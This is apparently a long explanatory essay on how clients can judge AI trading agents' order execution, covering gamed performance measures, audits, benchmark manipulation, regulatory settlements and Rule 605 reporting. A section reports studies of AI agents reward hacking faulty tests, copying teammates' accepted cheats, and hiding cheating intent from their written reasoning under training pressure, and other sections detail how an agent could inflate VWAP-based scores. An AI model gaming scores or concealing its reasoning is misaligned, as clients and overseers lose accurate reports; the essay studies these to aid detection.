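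*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), the working paper behind that article, shows how. Suppose a manager has $100 of clients' money in a safe asset and wants to report 10% more than the asset earns. The manager sells 110 options that each pay $1 if the stock market falls below a certain level within a short time, choosing the level so that each option sells for about 9.1 cents. The sale brings in $10, so the fund has $110, just enough to pay every buyer. The fund keeps the $110 if the market stays above that level and is left with nothing if the market falls below it. At a fair price of 9.1 cents, the chance of losing everything is about 9.1%, so the average outcome is still $100.

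The manager can repeat this every year. The chance of surviving for ten years is 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, and until the crash the fund beats the safe asset by a steady 10% a year. The typical hedge fund charges 2% of assets plus 20% of profits. Foster and Young calculate that on a $100 million fund, the unskilled manager would collect about $40 million in fees on average over the ten years. A manager who really could earn the extra 10% would collect more than $80 million.

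The construction assumes that the manager can sell options, that investors see the returns but not the positions, and, in the main theorem, that the contract never requires the manager to pay anything back. Foster and Young also considered several popular reforms, including bonuses that the fund pays only at the end and a rule that managers keep their own money in the fund, and found that none of them would keep out unskilled managers. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes in its published abstract that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their past returns alone.

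They argue that any penalty that deters an unskilled manager also deters a skilled one. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. The unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so the contract is worth taking only if the fee is above $15.9 million. But a skilled manager could have invested the same $10 million privately and made an extra $15.9 million over the ten years, and so won't accept a smaller fee either.

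This part probably doesn't carry over to execution. Skill at splitting orders wouldn't earn an operator 10% a year on the money tied up in a deposit, so a good operator gives up little by posting one, while a bad operator still expects to lose it. Penalties could therefore separate good execution from bad, even if they can't separate good investors from bad ones.

The point about track records does apply to execution, and the agent doesn't need options to produce a misleading record. Suppose it always buys with limit orders slightly below the market. On 99 orders in 100, the price falls to the limit and the agent beats the benchmark by 2 basis points. On the other, the price rises, the agent has to buy at a higher price, and the client loses 198 basis points. The average gain is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 198, which is zero. Yet a client who places 50 orders has a 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 60%, of seeing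 no losses. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and Foster and Young remark that a manager may be fooling himself as well as the investors.

Standard statistics make matters worse. The usual t-test compares the average gain with the variation around it, so it treats a gain repeated identically 50 times as certain. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) illustrates the problem with an invented fund that added 2% to its value every six months in exchange for a matching chance of ruin. By the t-test, the probability of so good a record without any skill was below 0.00001. The same test gave 0.00005 for Warren Buffett's highly successful company, Berkshire Hathaway, so the evidence of skill appeared stronger for the invented fund.

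Foster and colleagues proposed a test that remains valid even when a strategy's losses are rare. It uses Markov's inequality, which implies that if a sum of money can't fall below zero and isn't expected to grow, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of growing twentyfold. An investor who wants 5% significance should therefore ask for twentyfold growth, after adjusting for the market. The test gave the invented fund a p-value of 0.14, which isn't significant at that level, and Berkshire 0.013. A refined version gave Berkshire 0.00095, but Foster and colleagues point out that they chose Berkshire because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is far from significant. A client who tries 20 agents and keeps the one with the best record needs to make the same kind of correction.

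The test works for execution if the client knows the largest loss that an order can produce. If that loss is 198 basis points, the client can track an imaginary stake that grows by 2/198, or about 1%, with every gain of 2 basis points and falls to zero with a loss of 198. If the agent's true average is zero, the stake isn't expected to grow. Multiplying the stake by twenty takes 299 orders that each gain 2 basis points, with no losses, so 50 are far too few. If the largest possible loss were 1,980 basis points, the client would need almost 3,000 such orders.

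Limiting the loss therefore makes trading safer and the agent's record more informative. If the client forbids any purchase more than 50 basis points above the benchmark, an agent that averages zero must lose on about one order in 26. Its chance of completing 50 flawless orders in a row drops from 60% to 14%, and 77 flawless orders are enough for the test. However, a price limit also leaves more shares unbought, and the cost of leaving them unbought has no upper limit.

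### What random audits add, and when they deter

An auditor who examines the agent's orders, including canceled ones, can learn things that the fills don't show. Although all 50 fills in the example look like skill, the agent placed a limit order below the market every time, with no plan for a rising price. A competent auditor could notice this in the first order examined, so the client wouldn't have to wait for the loss of 198 basis points to find out.

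Random audits are much weaker against faults that occur on only a few orders. If an agent misreports 1% of its orders, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a false report, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. Audits are more useful as a deterrent against such faults. Holmstrom says checks can be made cheaper by doing them at random or only after a bad outcome. The second approach is common in practice, but it works badly for an agent with rare losses, since nothing triggers a check until the damage has happened. Holmstrom adds that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did, and penalties can be very high, even a tiny chance of being checked is enough to deter the agent.

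The condition behind that remark is:

Probability of detection × penalty > gain from misconduct

Suppose an operator, the firm that runs the agent, gains $2 an order by using a cheaper and slower source of prices than it promised. If an auditor examines one order in 50 and recognizes the fault in 80% of the bad orders it examines, the chance of detecting any given bad order is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. The penalty for each detected bad order would have to exceed $125 to make the practice unprofitable, and contracts may not allow that. An operator that charged $10 a month and had a liability cap like Public's, equal to a year's fees, would risk at most $120, assuming a court enforced the cap. After 100 bad orders it would have gained $200, so it would still profit even if detection were certain.

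The penalty also has to fall on someone who will respond to it. A human trader who fears a fine may take more care with the next order. A language model pays no fine, and someone would have to test whether mentioning penalties in its instructions changes how it trades. A penalty on the operator can affect which model the operator uses, how the operator instructs it and how much the operator spends on testing.

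Most failures of an AI agent gain the operator nothing beyond the money saved by not preventing them. Suppose that $50,000 of testing would prevent 10,000 bad orders a year. If 1.6% of bad orders are detected and each detected order carries a $125 penalty, those orders would cost the operator only $20,000 in expected penalties, less than the testing. With a $400 penalty, they would cost $64,000, and the testing would be worthwhile. A penalty large enough to deter cheating may therefore be too small to motivate the operator to prevent failures. And if clients connect their own agents to a brokerage account, as many do, there may be no separate operator to penalize, because the clients fill that role.

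A different contract could make audits unnecessary. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring has no value when the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent can then take on all the gains and losses. A firm that handles millions of small orders is nearly indifferent to risk. It could charge a fixed fee and guarantee the arrival price, keeping any savings and paying for any slippage. The client would then care only whether the firm could pay its losses on a very bad day, not how skilled the agent was.

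### When other traders can see the agent's decisions

To address the problem of hidden decisions, Foster and Young recommend that hedge funds reveal them. But anything that helps a client check an agent may also help another trader exploit it. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for "collective investment algorithms", or CoinAlgs, which are trading strategies that many investors share, such as robo-advisers and AI-run crypto funds.

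In the paper, an algorithm is private if outsiders can't fully predict its trades from public information, and transparent if they can. Both kinds are risky. An insider who knows what a private algorithm will do can trade against its investors. The paper's first theorem proves that an insider can have this advantage only if the algorithm is private. But a private algorithm doesn't always give insiders an advantage, since some secrets are useless to a trader.

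Transparency removes the insider's advantage by giving everyone the same information, but a rival can use that information to "sandwich" the algorithm. A rival who knows that the algorithm is about to buy 500 tokens buys a few first, which raises the price. The algorithm's purchase raises the price further, and the rival then sells at a profit.

Fábrega and colleagues prove that a price limit fully protects a trading algorithm in a single encounter with a rival, and that the algorithm then loses nothing by being transparent. If the algorithm refuses to pay more than slightly above the current price, a rival who buys first only makes the trade fail and gains nothing. When the two meet repeatedly, however, the rival can threaten to push the price past the limit every time, so that the algorithm never trades again unless it raises its limit and leaves the rival part of the profit. Carrying out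 the threat costs the rival money, so it is believable only if the rival has committed to it in advance, for example through a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The paper shows that a rival with such a commitment can force the algorithm to give up a share of its profit in every round.

A simulation estimated how much profit a trading algorithm could lose to sandwiching, in which a rival trades just before and just after the algorithm's order. The algorithm had perfect knowledge of future prices on Uniswap, a crypto exchange, and the simulation used market data from June 2024 to July 2025. Sandwiching reduced the algorithm's profit by 27.6% when the algorithm was transparent. When it was private except for leaking one bit, "buy" or "sell", about two minutes before each scheduled trade, its profit still fell by 17.8%. The rival did not sandwich small trades when the fees, at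 least 0.1% of the amount it put in, were more than it could earn.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a retail stock account. Real agents can't foresee prices, and a broker doesn't show a client's order to the public before sending it out, whereas traders on a blockchain can often get ahead of a trade they expect. The order for 400 shares in a heavily traded company isn't worth attacking, but thousands of similar orders might be. If thousands of clients tell the same model to trim their holdings every morning, anyone with access to that model can run it on the same data and roughly predict their orders. Fábrega and colleagues stress that a rival doesn't need the algorithm's code, only the ability to query it.

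Agents that trade from public crypto wallets are more exposed, as Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) note in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. Their investors still can't fully verify them, because the blockchain records what an agent's wallet did but not whether software or a person made the decision.

A client with a private agent can avoid much of this danger by seeing the records in confidence, since the danger comes from what other traders learn. That is harder when many clients share an agent, because any of them may be rivals, and showing one client the agent's rules helps that client predict the others' trades.

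Delaying disclosure is a better answer, though not a complete one. *The CoinAlg Bind* defines privacy in terms of future trades, so a record of a finished order does no harm in itself. An agent that buys 10,000 shares by noon could release the records of every child order at 12:05, and the client could evaluate them all without having helped anyone trade against the order. But past trades may reveal future ones, as Fábrega and colleagues mention. If an agent sells a million shares over five days, publishing the first day's trades after the close would warn the market about the other four, so the delay has to last until the parent order is complete.

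If the agent follows a standing instruction, no delay in publishing its trading records is long enough, because a rival can use last month's trades to predict next month's. Hiding the exact times of the trades doesn't solve this. In one set of simulations, a rival made a substantial profit against an algorithm that traded at random moments, knowing only the average interval between trades. Fábrega and colleagues suggest choosing among good trades at random, which makes prediction harder but sometimes means taking a slightly worse trade. A client could also give the detailed records only to an auditor and publish averages.

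A bad agent keeps trading until someone reads the records. At ten orders a day, a month's delay means about 200 more orders before the client can react. Delay also gives the agent or its operator time to alter the records, so the client needs a copy that is made when the orders are sent and that neither of them can change.

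## How a score can improve when the trading does not

A client with a tamper-proof copy of every order still has to turn the orders into a score, and an agent can improve most scores without saving the client any money. It may do so deliberately or because its developers trained it on a measure with a loophole. Even without either cause, a client who tries several agents and keeps the one with the best score will tend to choose one whose habits happen to inflate it. All the methods described here work even when the agent reports every price and quantity accurately.

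### Trading enough to move the benchmark

Because the VWAP includes the agent's own trades, an agent that trades enough pulls the benchmark toward its own price. Suppose a stock stands at $100.00 when an order to buy 60,000 shares arrives. The agent buys them all at $100.50, while other people trade 40,000 shares at $100.00. The VWAP is then:

(40,000 × $100.00 + 60,000 × $100.50) ÷ 100,000 = $100.30

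Measured from the arrival price, the purchase cost the client 50 basis points, or $30,000. Measured from the VWAP, it cost 20 cents a share, or about 20 basis points. The general rule is:

Slippage against VWAP = (1 − agent's share of volume) × (agent's average price − everyone else's average price)

An agent's own trades count toward the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), so it can lower its measured slippage by trading a larger share of the volume, even though this usually raises the price the client pays. An agent that does 60% of the trading and pays 50 cents a share more than everyone else has a slippage of 20 cents against the VWAP. If it did 90% of the trading and paid a dollar more, its slippage would fall to 10 cents. Madhavan (2002) points out that for large blocks of less liquid stocks, the VWAP essentially reflects the trade itself, which leaves a trader little reason to control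 costs.

An auditor can recalculate the VWAP without the agent's trades, which in the example gives $100.00 and restores the full 50 basis points of slippage. But this correction fails if the agent's buying also raised the price for everyone else. Had the other 40,000 shares also traded at $100.50, the agent's slippage would be zero whether or not the average included its own trades. The arrival price is a better check because the agent's trades can't change a price that predates them. Madhavan likewise exempts only pre-trade benchmarks from the criticism that traders can game them. On a single order, a gap between slippage measured against the arrival price and against VWAP may just reflect a rising market. If the gap grows with the agent's share of volume over many orders, the agent's own trading is the more likely cause.

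A broker can also profit from moving the VWAP. Under a guaranteed-VWAP contract, the client pays the day's VWAP whatever the broker paid for the shares. Suppose the broker buys the 60,000 shares early at an average of $100.25, pushing the price up to $100.50. Others trade 40,000 shares at that price during the rest of the day, so the VWAP is $100.35. The client pays the VWAP and therefore has zero slippage against it, but has paid 35 basis points more than the arrival price. The broker keeps 10 cents a share, or $6,000. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Chen modeled such contracts and found that brokers trade earlier when their purchases have a more lasting effect on the price. A guarantee of the arrival price doesn't create this incentive.

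### Controlling when measurement starts and stops

The arrival price is a reliable benchmark only if someone other than the agent decides when the order arrived. Suppose an agent splits an order for 10,000 shares of a $50 stock into ten equal child orders, and each one pushes the midpoint up by two cents. The agent always pays half a cent over the current midpoint. If it measures each child order against the midpoint when that child order arrived, it reports a cost of 1 basis point. But the midpoint had risen by an average of nine cents when the agent bought, so the client paid an average of 9.5 cents per share over the original midpoint, or 19 basis points.

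Canceling an order and sending a new one can also reset the price against which cost is measured. Suppose the midpoint is $50.00 when the client gives the instruction, and the agent places a limit order to buy at $49.99. The midpoint rises to $50.30, so the agent cancels the order, sends a market order instead and pays $50.31. The cost is 1 cent a share, or 2 basis points, when measured from the new order's arrival price, but 31 cents, or 62 basis points, when measured from the client's instruction.

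If the agent doesn't replace the canceled order, the fills don't include the cost of missing the trade. Suppose a client gives ten instructions to buy equal amounts of stock. The agent fills eight of them at 2 basis points below the arrival price and cancels the other two after those stocks rise by 1%. A report on completed trades would show a gain of 2 basis points. If the client values the missing shares at their later prices, the ten instructions cost an average of 18.4 basis points.

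An auditor can check for all three by scoring the client's instructions instead of the agent's orders. The auditor takes the starting time from the client's message, attaches every later order and cancellation to that message, and values unbought shares by a rule the client set in advance. The auditor can also average, over many instructions, how much the price moves between the message and the agent's first order. If the price regularly moves against the client then, the delay costs the client money, even if the agent had a good reason for it.

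This check is hard to apply to a standing instruction such as "buy good companies when they look cheap". Nobody has a list of the purchases the client intended, so the agent can skip the difficult ones without anyone noticing. The client could require the agent to record each decision to buy before sending the first order for that purchase, but the agent can still leave some out.

### Choosing the comparison and the orders

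An agent that picks its benchmark after trading can appear skilled by luck alone. Suppose its slippage averages zero against both the arrival price and the VWAP, with a standard deviation of 30 basis points for each and a correlation of 0.5 between them. If it reports the better figure for each order, it will show an average gain of about 12 basis points.

Mutual funds also change the benchmarks in their published records. A US fund that adopts a new index may compare its past returns with that index. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected benchmark changes from prospectuses and found that funds added indexes that had done worse and dropped ones that had done better, which materially improved the funds' apparent performance. They propose that regulators let funds compare past returns only with the benchmark they named at the time. A trading client can apply the same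 rule by recalculating each order's score with the benchmark in force when the agent received the order.

A pass mark, such as "within 5 basis points of the VWAP", gives an agent another reason to adjust its trading or its reporting. If it does so to pass, an unusual number of results should fall just inside the limit. Carhart used this reasoning to study mutual funds suspected of pushing up the prices of their own holdings at the end of the year. He rejected the idea that funds did so to finish just ahead of the S&P 500 index, so the method can also provide evidence against a suspicion.

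Averages also depend on the mix of orders. Suppose an agent fills ten orders of $100,000 at a cost of 30 basis points each and 90 orders of $1,000 at 2 basis points each. The next month it fills the large orders less well and splits its easy trades more finely:

| | Large orders | Small orders | Average per order | Average per dollar | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 at 30 bp | 90 at 2 bp | 4.8 bp | 27.7 bp | $3,018 |
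| Second month | 10 at 35 bp | 190 at 2 bp | 3.7 bp | 29.7 bp | $3,538 |

The average per order improves while the client pays $520 more. Weighting the average by dollars corrects the figures here, but an agent could also improve the weighted average by adding large, easy trades. A fair comparison has to match orders by size, type and stock.

Misclassified orders can distort official statistics even when no one intends to make them look better. In 2026 FINRA fined the broker Liquidnet $250,000 over its monthly public reports on execution quality. According to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2026*, the statistics were inaccurate because Liquidnet had mistakenly included about 67 million orders that needed special handling and didn't belong in the reports.

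### Rare losses and the manipulation-proof measure

None of these corrections helps with rare large losses. One agent in the last section, for example, gained 2 basis points on each of 99 orders and lost 198 on the hundredth. Researchers have looked for a score that an unskilled fund manager could not raise by taking such risks.

The Sharpe ratio, a standard score for funds, divides the average return above a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of that return. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes several ways to inflate it. A manager can sell options, as Foster and Young's imagined manager does. Until the options have to pay out, the fund has a profit with no variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. A manager who has a lucky start can also move everything into safe assets for the rest of the year, which preserves the gain and reduces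 the variation.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that gaming could substantially raise popular measures even when trading was expensive. They also worked out the conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists, and what form it must take:

Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln{average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ)}

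Here r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the risk-free return, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The score, Θ, is the steady annual return above the risk-free rate that such an investor would find as good as the fund's record. Suppose ρ is 3, the risk-free return is zero, and a fund gains 20% one year and loses 10% the next. Its average return is 5%, but its score is 1.8%. A fund that earned 5% in both years would score 4.9%.

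Rácz explains that the measure must give each fund a single score that doesn't depend on the fund's size and is consistent with the standard theory of market prices. A manager with no special information must also be unable to raise the score by departing from the market benchmark, although a well-informed manager can. To meet this last requirement, the formula deducts more for a loss than it adds for an equal gain, so borrowing to take larger bets doesn't automatically raise the score. It also counts each period separately, so a manager gains nothing by changing the fund's risk just because the year began well. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalizes the risk of extreme losses, which the standard deviation can miss.

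The measure doesn't protect against false returns, however. Contrary to what Rácz says, the formula implies that a manager can raise the score by smoothing, which means spreading gains and losses evenly over the reported periods. If the fund that gained 20% and lost 10% instead reported a gain of 3.9% in each year, investors would end up with the same money, but the score would rise from 1.8% to 3.8%.

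The measure also doesn't reveal a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Foster and Young's option seller, who earns 10% a year until the fund collapses, scores about 9.5% for as long as the fund survives. A single total loss then takes the score to minus infinity. An unskilled manager can't expect a better score on average, but any particular manager may still be lucky. However, Guasoni et al. (2011) found that strategies that manufacture apparent skill usually carry so much risk that the results aren't statistically significant. Apparent skill is easier to manufacture when options are expensive relative to how much the underlying investment moves.

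A related check looks for results that are too steady. The "doubt ratio", which Rácz credits to Brown and colleagues, is roughly one plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance of those returns. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests flagged 27 of those as suspicious. The agent with 50 identical gains of 2 basis points would have an infinite doubt ratio, so this check would flag it before the loss. But a threshold of 150 would be too low for judging execution. An honest agent that gained 2 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 basis points, would have a ratio of about 400 because the returns are so small.

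The manipulation-proof measure works poorly for order execution for the same reason. Suppose the client treats each order as one period and scores all 100 orders, including the loss of 198 basis points, with ρ set at 3. The score is about −0.06 basis points, compared with a plain average of zero. An investor with that attitude to risk hardly minds losing 2% on one order in a hundred, so the formula barely adjusts the average for risk. If the loss hasn't happened yet, both methods give the agent a gain of 2 basis points.

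The theory also relies on conditions that execution doesn't meet. A fund's return covers all the money in the fund, whereas average slippage covers only the orders included in it. A fund manager in the theory takes market prices as given, but a trading agent can move both the price and the benchmark. Implementation shortfall comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it covers the whole order and starts from a price that the agent can't move. A client could apply the formula to the real portfolio's return relative to the paper portfolio's, though the original proof doesn't cover that version. For ordinary orders, reporting the average and the worst result would be more useful.

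### Claims that regulators tested

Three settlements show how these measurement weaknesses have affected customers of brokers and trading firms. All three involved companies rather than AI agents, and each company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm that fills orders for retail brokers, told some of those brokers that a market order would trade at the best price "currently available in the marketplace". The SEC found this misleading in its 2017 order against the firm because of two algorithms the firm used until January 2010. Both compared the public price feed with faster, more detailed feeds that exchanges sell.

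One algorithm, FastFill, acted when the exchange feeds showed a better price than the public feed. If the public offer was $10.01 and an exchange feed showed $10.00, FastFill sold the customer shares at $10.01, often with a small discount. A fill at $10.009 would count as a price improvement of a tenth of a cent over the public quote, though it was nine-tenths of a cent worse than the price Citadel Securities could see. The other algorithm, SmartProvide, acted when the public price was better. It displayed an order at a still better price for up to five seconds instead of filling the customer's order at once. About 18% of the shares got that price, but some of the remaining orders filled at a worse price than they would have got immediately.

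The firm agreed to pay about $22.7 million: $5.2 million in profits, almost $1.5 million in interest and a $16 million penalty. The evidence was the difference between the two sets of prices at the moment of each order, which a customer with only public quotes could not have seen. The SEC did not explain how it discovered the practice. FastFill handled only about 0.4% of the firm's orders. It improved the overall price for many larger orders because it filled them completely at the public price, even when few shares were available at that price, but many smaller orders did worse.

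Robinhood made a broader claim in October 2018, after press reports about the payments it received from trading firms. It stated on its website that its execution quality and speed "matches or beats what's found at other major brokerages". It supported this with one statistic on speed and another on the share of orders in S&P 500 stocks that filled within the NBBO. The second was an easy test because it covered only large companies and counted a fill a hundredth of a cent inside the quote the same as one at the midpoint.

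According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), trading firms had told Robinhood that higher payments to the broker would leave less money for price improvement. One firm said that large brokers typically took 20% of the combined value of the payments and price improvement, leaving 80% for their customers. Robinhood negotiated to take about 80% itself. Its software sent each order to the firm that had recently given the most price improvement in that stock, but it chose only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's terms. An agent could similarly report that it always picked the best available option without mentioning how few options it had.

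Robinhood's own data contradicted the claim. In October 2018 employees began comparing its results with competitors' and found that most of Robinhood's were worse. A fuller analysis in March 2019 found that a smaller share of its orders received price improvement, and that the improvement was smaller per order, per share and per dollar. For most orders above 100 shares, customers would have done better at a competitor even after paying its commission of about $5. Customers lost more than $15 on average on orders above 500 shares, and more than $23 on those above 2,000. Robinhood removed the claim in June 2019 after SEC examiners questioned it. The SEC (2020) put customers' losses at $34.1 million after allowing for the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty, which also settled charges that it had hidden the payments and neglected its duty of best execution.

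FINRA faulted the broker tastytrade for poorly checking its order execution. On its page *Rule 606 Routing Reports*, tastytrade tells customers that its router decides where to send orders "to obtain favorable execution", but FINRA did not accuse it of misleading anyone. From January 2020 to January 2023, tastytrade sent all its customers' stock orders to five trading firms that paid for them. Its best execution committee met every quarter and reviewed price improvement, speed and the share of orders filled.

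In a *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* that it accepted in July 2026, FINRA found these reviews inadequate. The committee saw only totals for each trading firm and didn't separate orders that could trade at once from those that had to wait. It looked at price improvement but not at price disimprovement, when a customer gets a worse price than the quote. If half the orders gain a cent and half lose one, a report on improvements alone shows a one-cent benefit, even though the gains and losses cancel out. The committee also never compared the five firms with venues it didn't use. FINRA fined tastytrade $850,000.

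The evidence came from omissions in the committee's own reports. FINRA gave no estimate of customers' losses, so the case doesn't establish that they received bad prices, and the broker couldn't have known whether they did. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Goldman's Folio With $1.3M Fine* (2026) describes a similar case against Folio Investments, which for years had sent nearly all its orders to three trading firms without comparing them with competitors.

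### What is known about AI agents

These firms had a financial motive, which a language model lacks. But AI models do exploit flawed measures without anyone asking them to, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The best evidence comes from programming, where an agent may, for example, write a program that detects the test and prints the expected answer without solving the problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on how this behavior starts and spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

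Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

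After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of agents also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching a cheat only partly stopped others from cheating. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

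The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

None of these agents traded anything, so the results don't show how often trading agents game their scores. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that an honest agent was certain to fail. An honest trading agent usually gets a middling score rather than failing, so it may have less reason to cheat. But trading offers more ways to game a score without breaking an explicit rule. A reviewer can see that a program contains the expected answer to a test, but an agent that does 60% of the trading in a stock may be inflating the VWAP or may just need to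 fill the order quickly.

The finding about the single sentence is probably the most relevant to trading clients. An agent given an instruction such as "an order counts as successful if it is within 5 basis points of the VWAP" also learns which result the system will accept. The spread of cheating between agents could matter too, because some investors run teams of agents in one account. If one agent cancels and re-enters an order to get a better score, another may read about it in the shared records and do the same. But written notes alone may have only a weak effect. When Vaid gave new agents only the notes of agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those given an empty record.

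Asking an agent to explain its trades is not a reliable safeguard. Vaid cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models during training when their written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing that intention in their reasoning.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes tests that the agent can't see. A trading client could likewise tell the agent to buy the shares by noon as cheaply as possible, and leave the exact scoring formula with an auditor before trading starts. The benchmark would still be fixed in advance, but the agent would not know which formula to optimize. A researcher could test whether trading agents do optimize the formula by giving two groups of agents identical orders in thinly traded stocks, and telling one group that the score uses the VWAP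 and the other that it uses the arrival price. If the VWAP group took a larger share of the volume and paid more than the other group, that would be direct evidence of gaming.

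## Published execution statistics and what they leave out

US trading venues and large brokers publish monthly statistics on how well they fill orders. They calculate these figures by methods set by the SEC's Rule 605, so a trading agent can't choose the benchmark or leave out its bad days. Rule 606 requires brokers to report every quarter where they send orders and what they receive in return. The SEC adopted both rules in 2000 to help customers compare brokers and venues. Neither rule covers what happens before an order reaches a broker.

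### How a Rule 605 report works

Market centers (exchanges, other trading systems, and dealers that fill customers' orders themselves) have published these reports from the start. Since August 2026, brokers have had to publish them too if they have at least 100,000 customer accounts that trade exchange-listed stocks. A firm that acts as both a broker and a market center publishes a separate report for each role (FINRA, *Information Notice 6/17/26*, 2026). Every report must stay on a free public website for three years, according to a FINRA filing (2025).

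The reports cover market and limit orders in listed stocks, but not options or crypto. They also leave out orders with special instructions, such as an order to trade at the closing price, and "not held" orders, in which the customer lets the broker decide when and at what price to trade.

An SEC order in the Federal Register (2026) describes when reporting firms start timing orders. For an order that can trade at once, timing starts when the firm receives it, and the firm compares the fill with the quotes at the time of receipt. A limit order priced away from the market counts only if the quotes reach its price. Suppose the best bid is $49.98 and an agent enters a limit order to buy at $49.90. Timing starts if the best bid falls to $49.90. If the stock rises to $51 instead, the order never enters the statistics, although the client has missed a gain of about a dollar a share.

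The detailed report is a large data file with a row for each combination of stock, order type and order size. Each row shows how many shares filled, how many the customer canceled and how long the fills took. It also gives the average effective spread, the E/Q ratio and the number of shares that filled inside, at or outside the best quotes. The realized spread column estimates what the dealer on the other side earned.

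A client can compare its agent's fills with these rows. The client whose agent sold 400 shares at the bid of $49.98 got two cents a share less than the midpoint. If the broker's row for market orders of that size in that stock shows an average E/Q of 0.5, a typical sale at a four-cent spread would have been at $49.99. A year of fills at the bid would be a good reason to question the broker, though a single one isn't evidence of a fault.

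### The 2024 amendments and the 2026 exemptions

Before the SEC amended Rule 605 in 2024, only market centers had to report execution statistics, and their reports excluded orders for fewer than 100 shares. Customers could see how well a market center filled orders from all brokers combined, but not how well their own broker's orders were filled. In *Statement On Adoption Of Amendments To Rule 605*, Crenshaw (2024), then an SEC commissioner, cited a study that found the original rule had improved execution, but said the reports had become less informative because the SEC hadn't substantively updated their contents since 2000.

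In addition to large brokers, the amendments in the SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) added small orders to the reports. The reports now group orders by dollar value and list fractional-share and odd-lot orders separately (an odd lot is smaller than the standard trading unit, which is 100 shares for most stocks). They also cover stop orders and some orders that customers send outside trading hours. Firms must now report E/Q, and they record times to the millisecond.

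Each firm must also publish a short summary, with one section for S&P 500 stocks and another for the rest. The SEC provides a standard data format and a tool that turns a summary's data file into a readable PDF (SEC, *2025 Order Execution Summary (OES) Data Report*, 2025).

Since November 2026, reports must also compare fills with the best displayed odd-lot price when it beats the NBBO, which ignores most odd lots. The SEC kept this date when it delayed the rest of the rule. Suppose the national best bid is $49.98 but someone is bidding $49.99 for 40 shares. A client who sells 40 shares at $49.985 gets half a cent per share more than the national best bid but half a cent less than the odd-lot bid, and the old measure would have included only the improvement.

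The SEC had first set a deadline of December 2025 for the main amendments and then moved it to 1 August 2026, with the first reports due before the end of September. In April it settled several exemptions:

- Orders that could trade at once drop out if they arrive during an announced trading halt. They also drop out if they arrive less than five minutes before the halt and are still unfilled when it starts.
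- Orders that depend on the NBBO drop out if the best bid has stood above the best offer for 30 seconds or more, because such quotes are unreliable.
- Firms may omit stocks that average five trades a day or fewer in each of the preceding six months.
- A broker needn't publish a separate market-center report if the only orders it fills itself are sales of fractional shares left over from reinvested or stock dividends.

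The SEC also ended an old exemption for orders received by phone or other manual means. It excludes trading halts on the grounds that they would make the statistics unrepresentative of a firm's normal trading. That is sensible for comparing brokers, but it leaves out some of the worst times to have an agent trading unattended. If an agent sends a market sell order two minutes before a halt and it fills 10% lower when trading resumes, the client bears a loss that the report doesn't count.

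### Figures that brokers choose to publish

Many brokers already published execution figures voluntarily, on terms they chose themselves. Altruist's *Q1 2026 execution quality* (2026) and TradeZero's *Execution Quality* (2026) both cover orders of 100 to 1,999 shares:

| Broker and orders | Filled better than the NBBO | Filled at the NBBO or better | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, first quarter | 96.25% | 99.93% | 0.007 |
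| TradeZero, market orders, second quarter | 70.12% | 96.67% | 0.081 |
| TradeZero, limit orders that could trade at once, second quarter | 62.52% | 98.77% | 0.040 |

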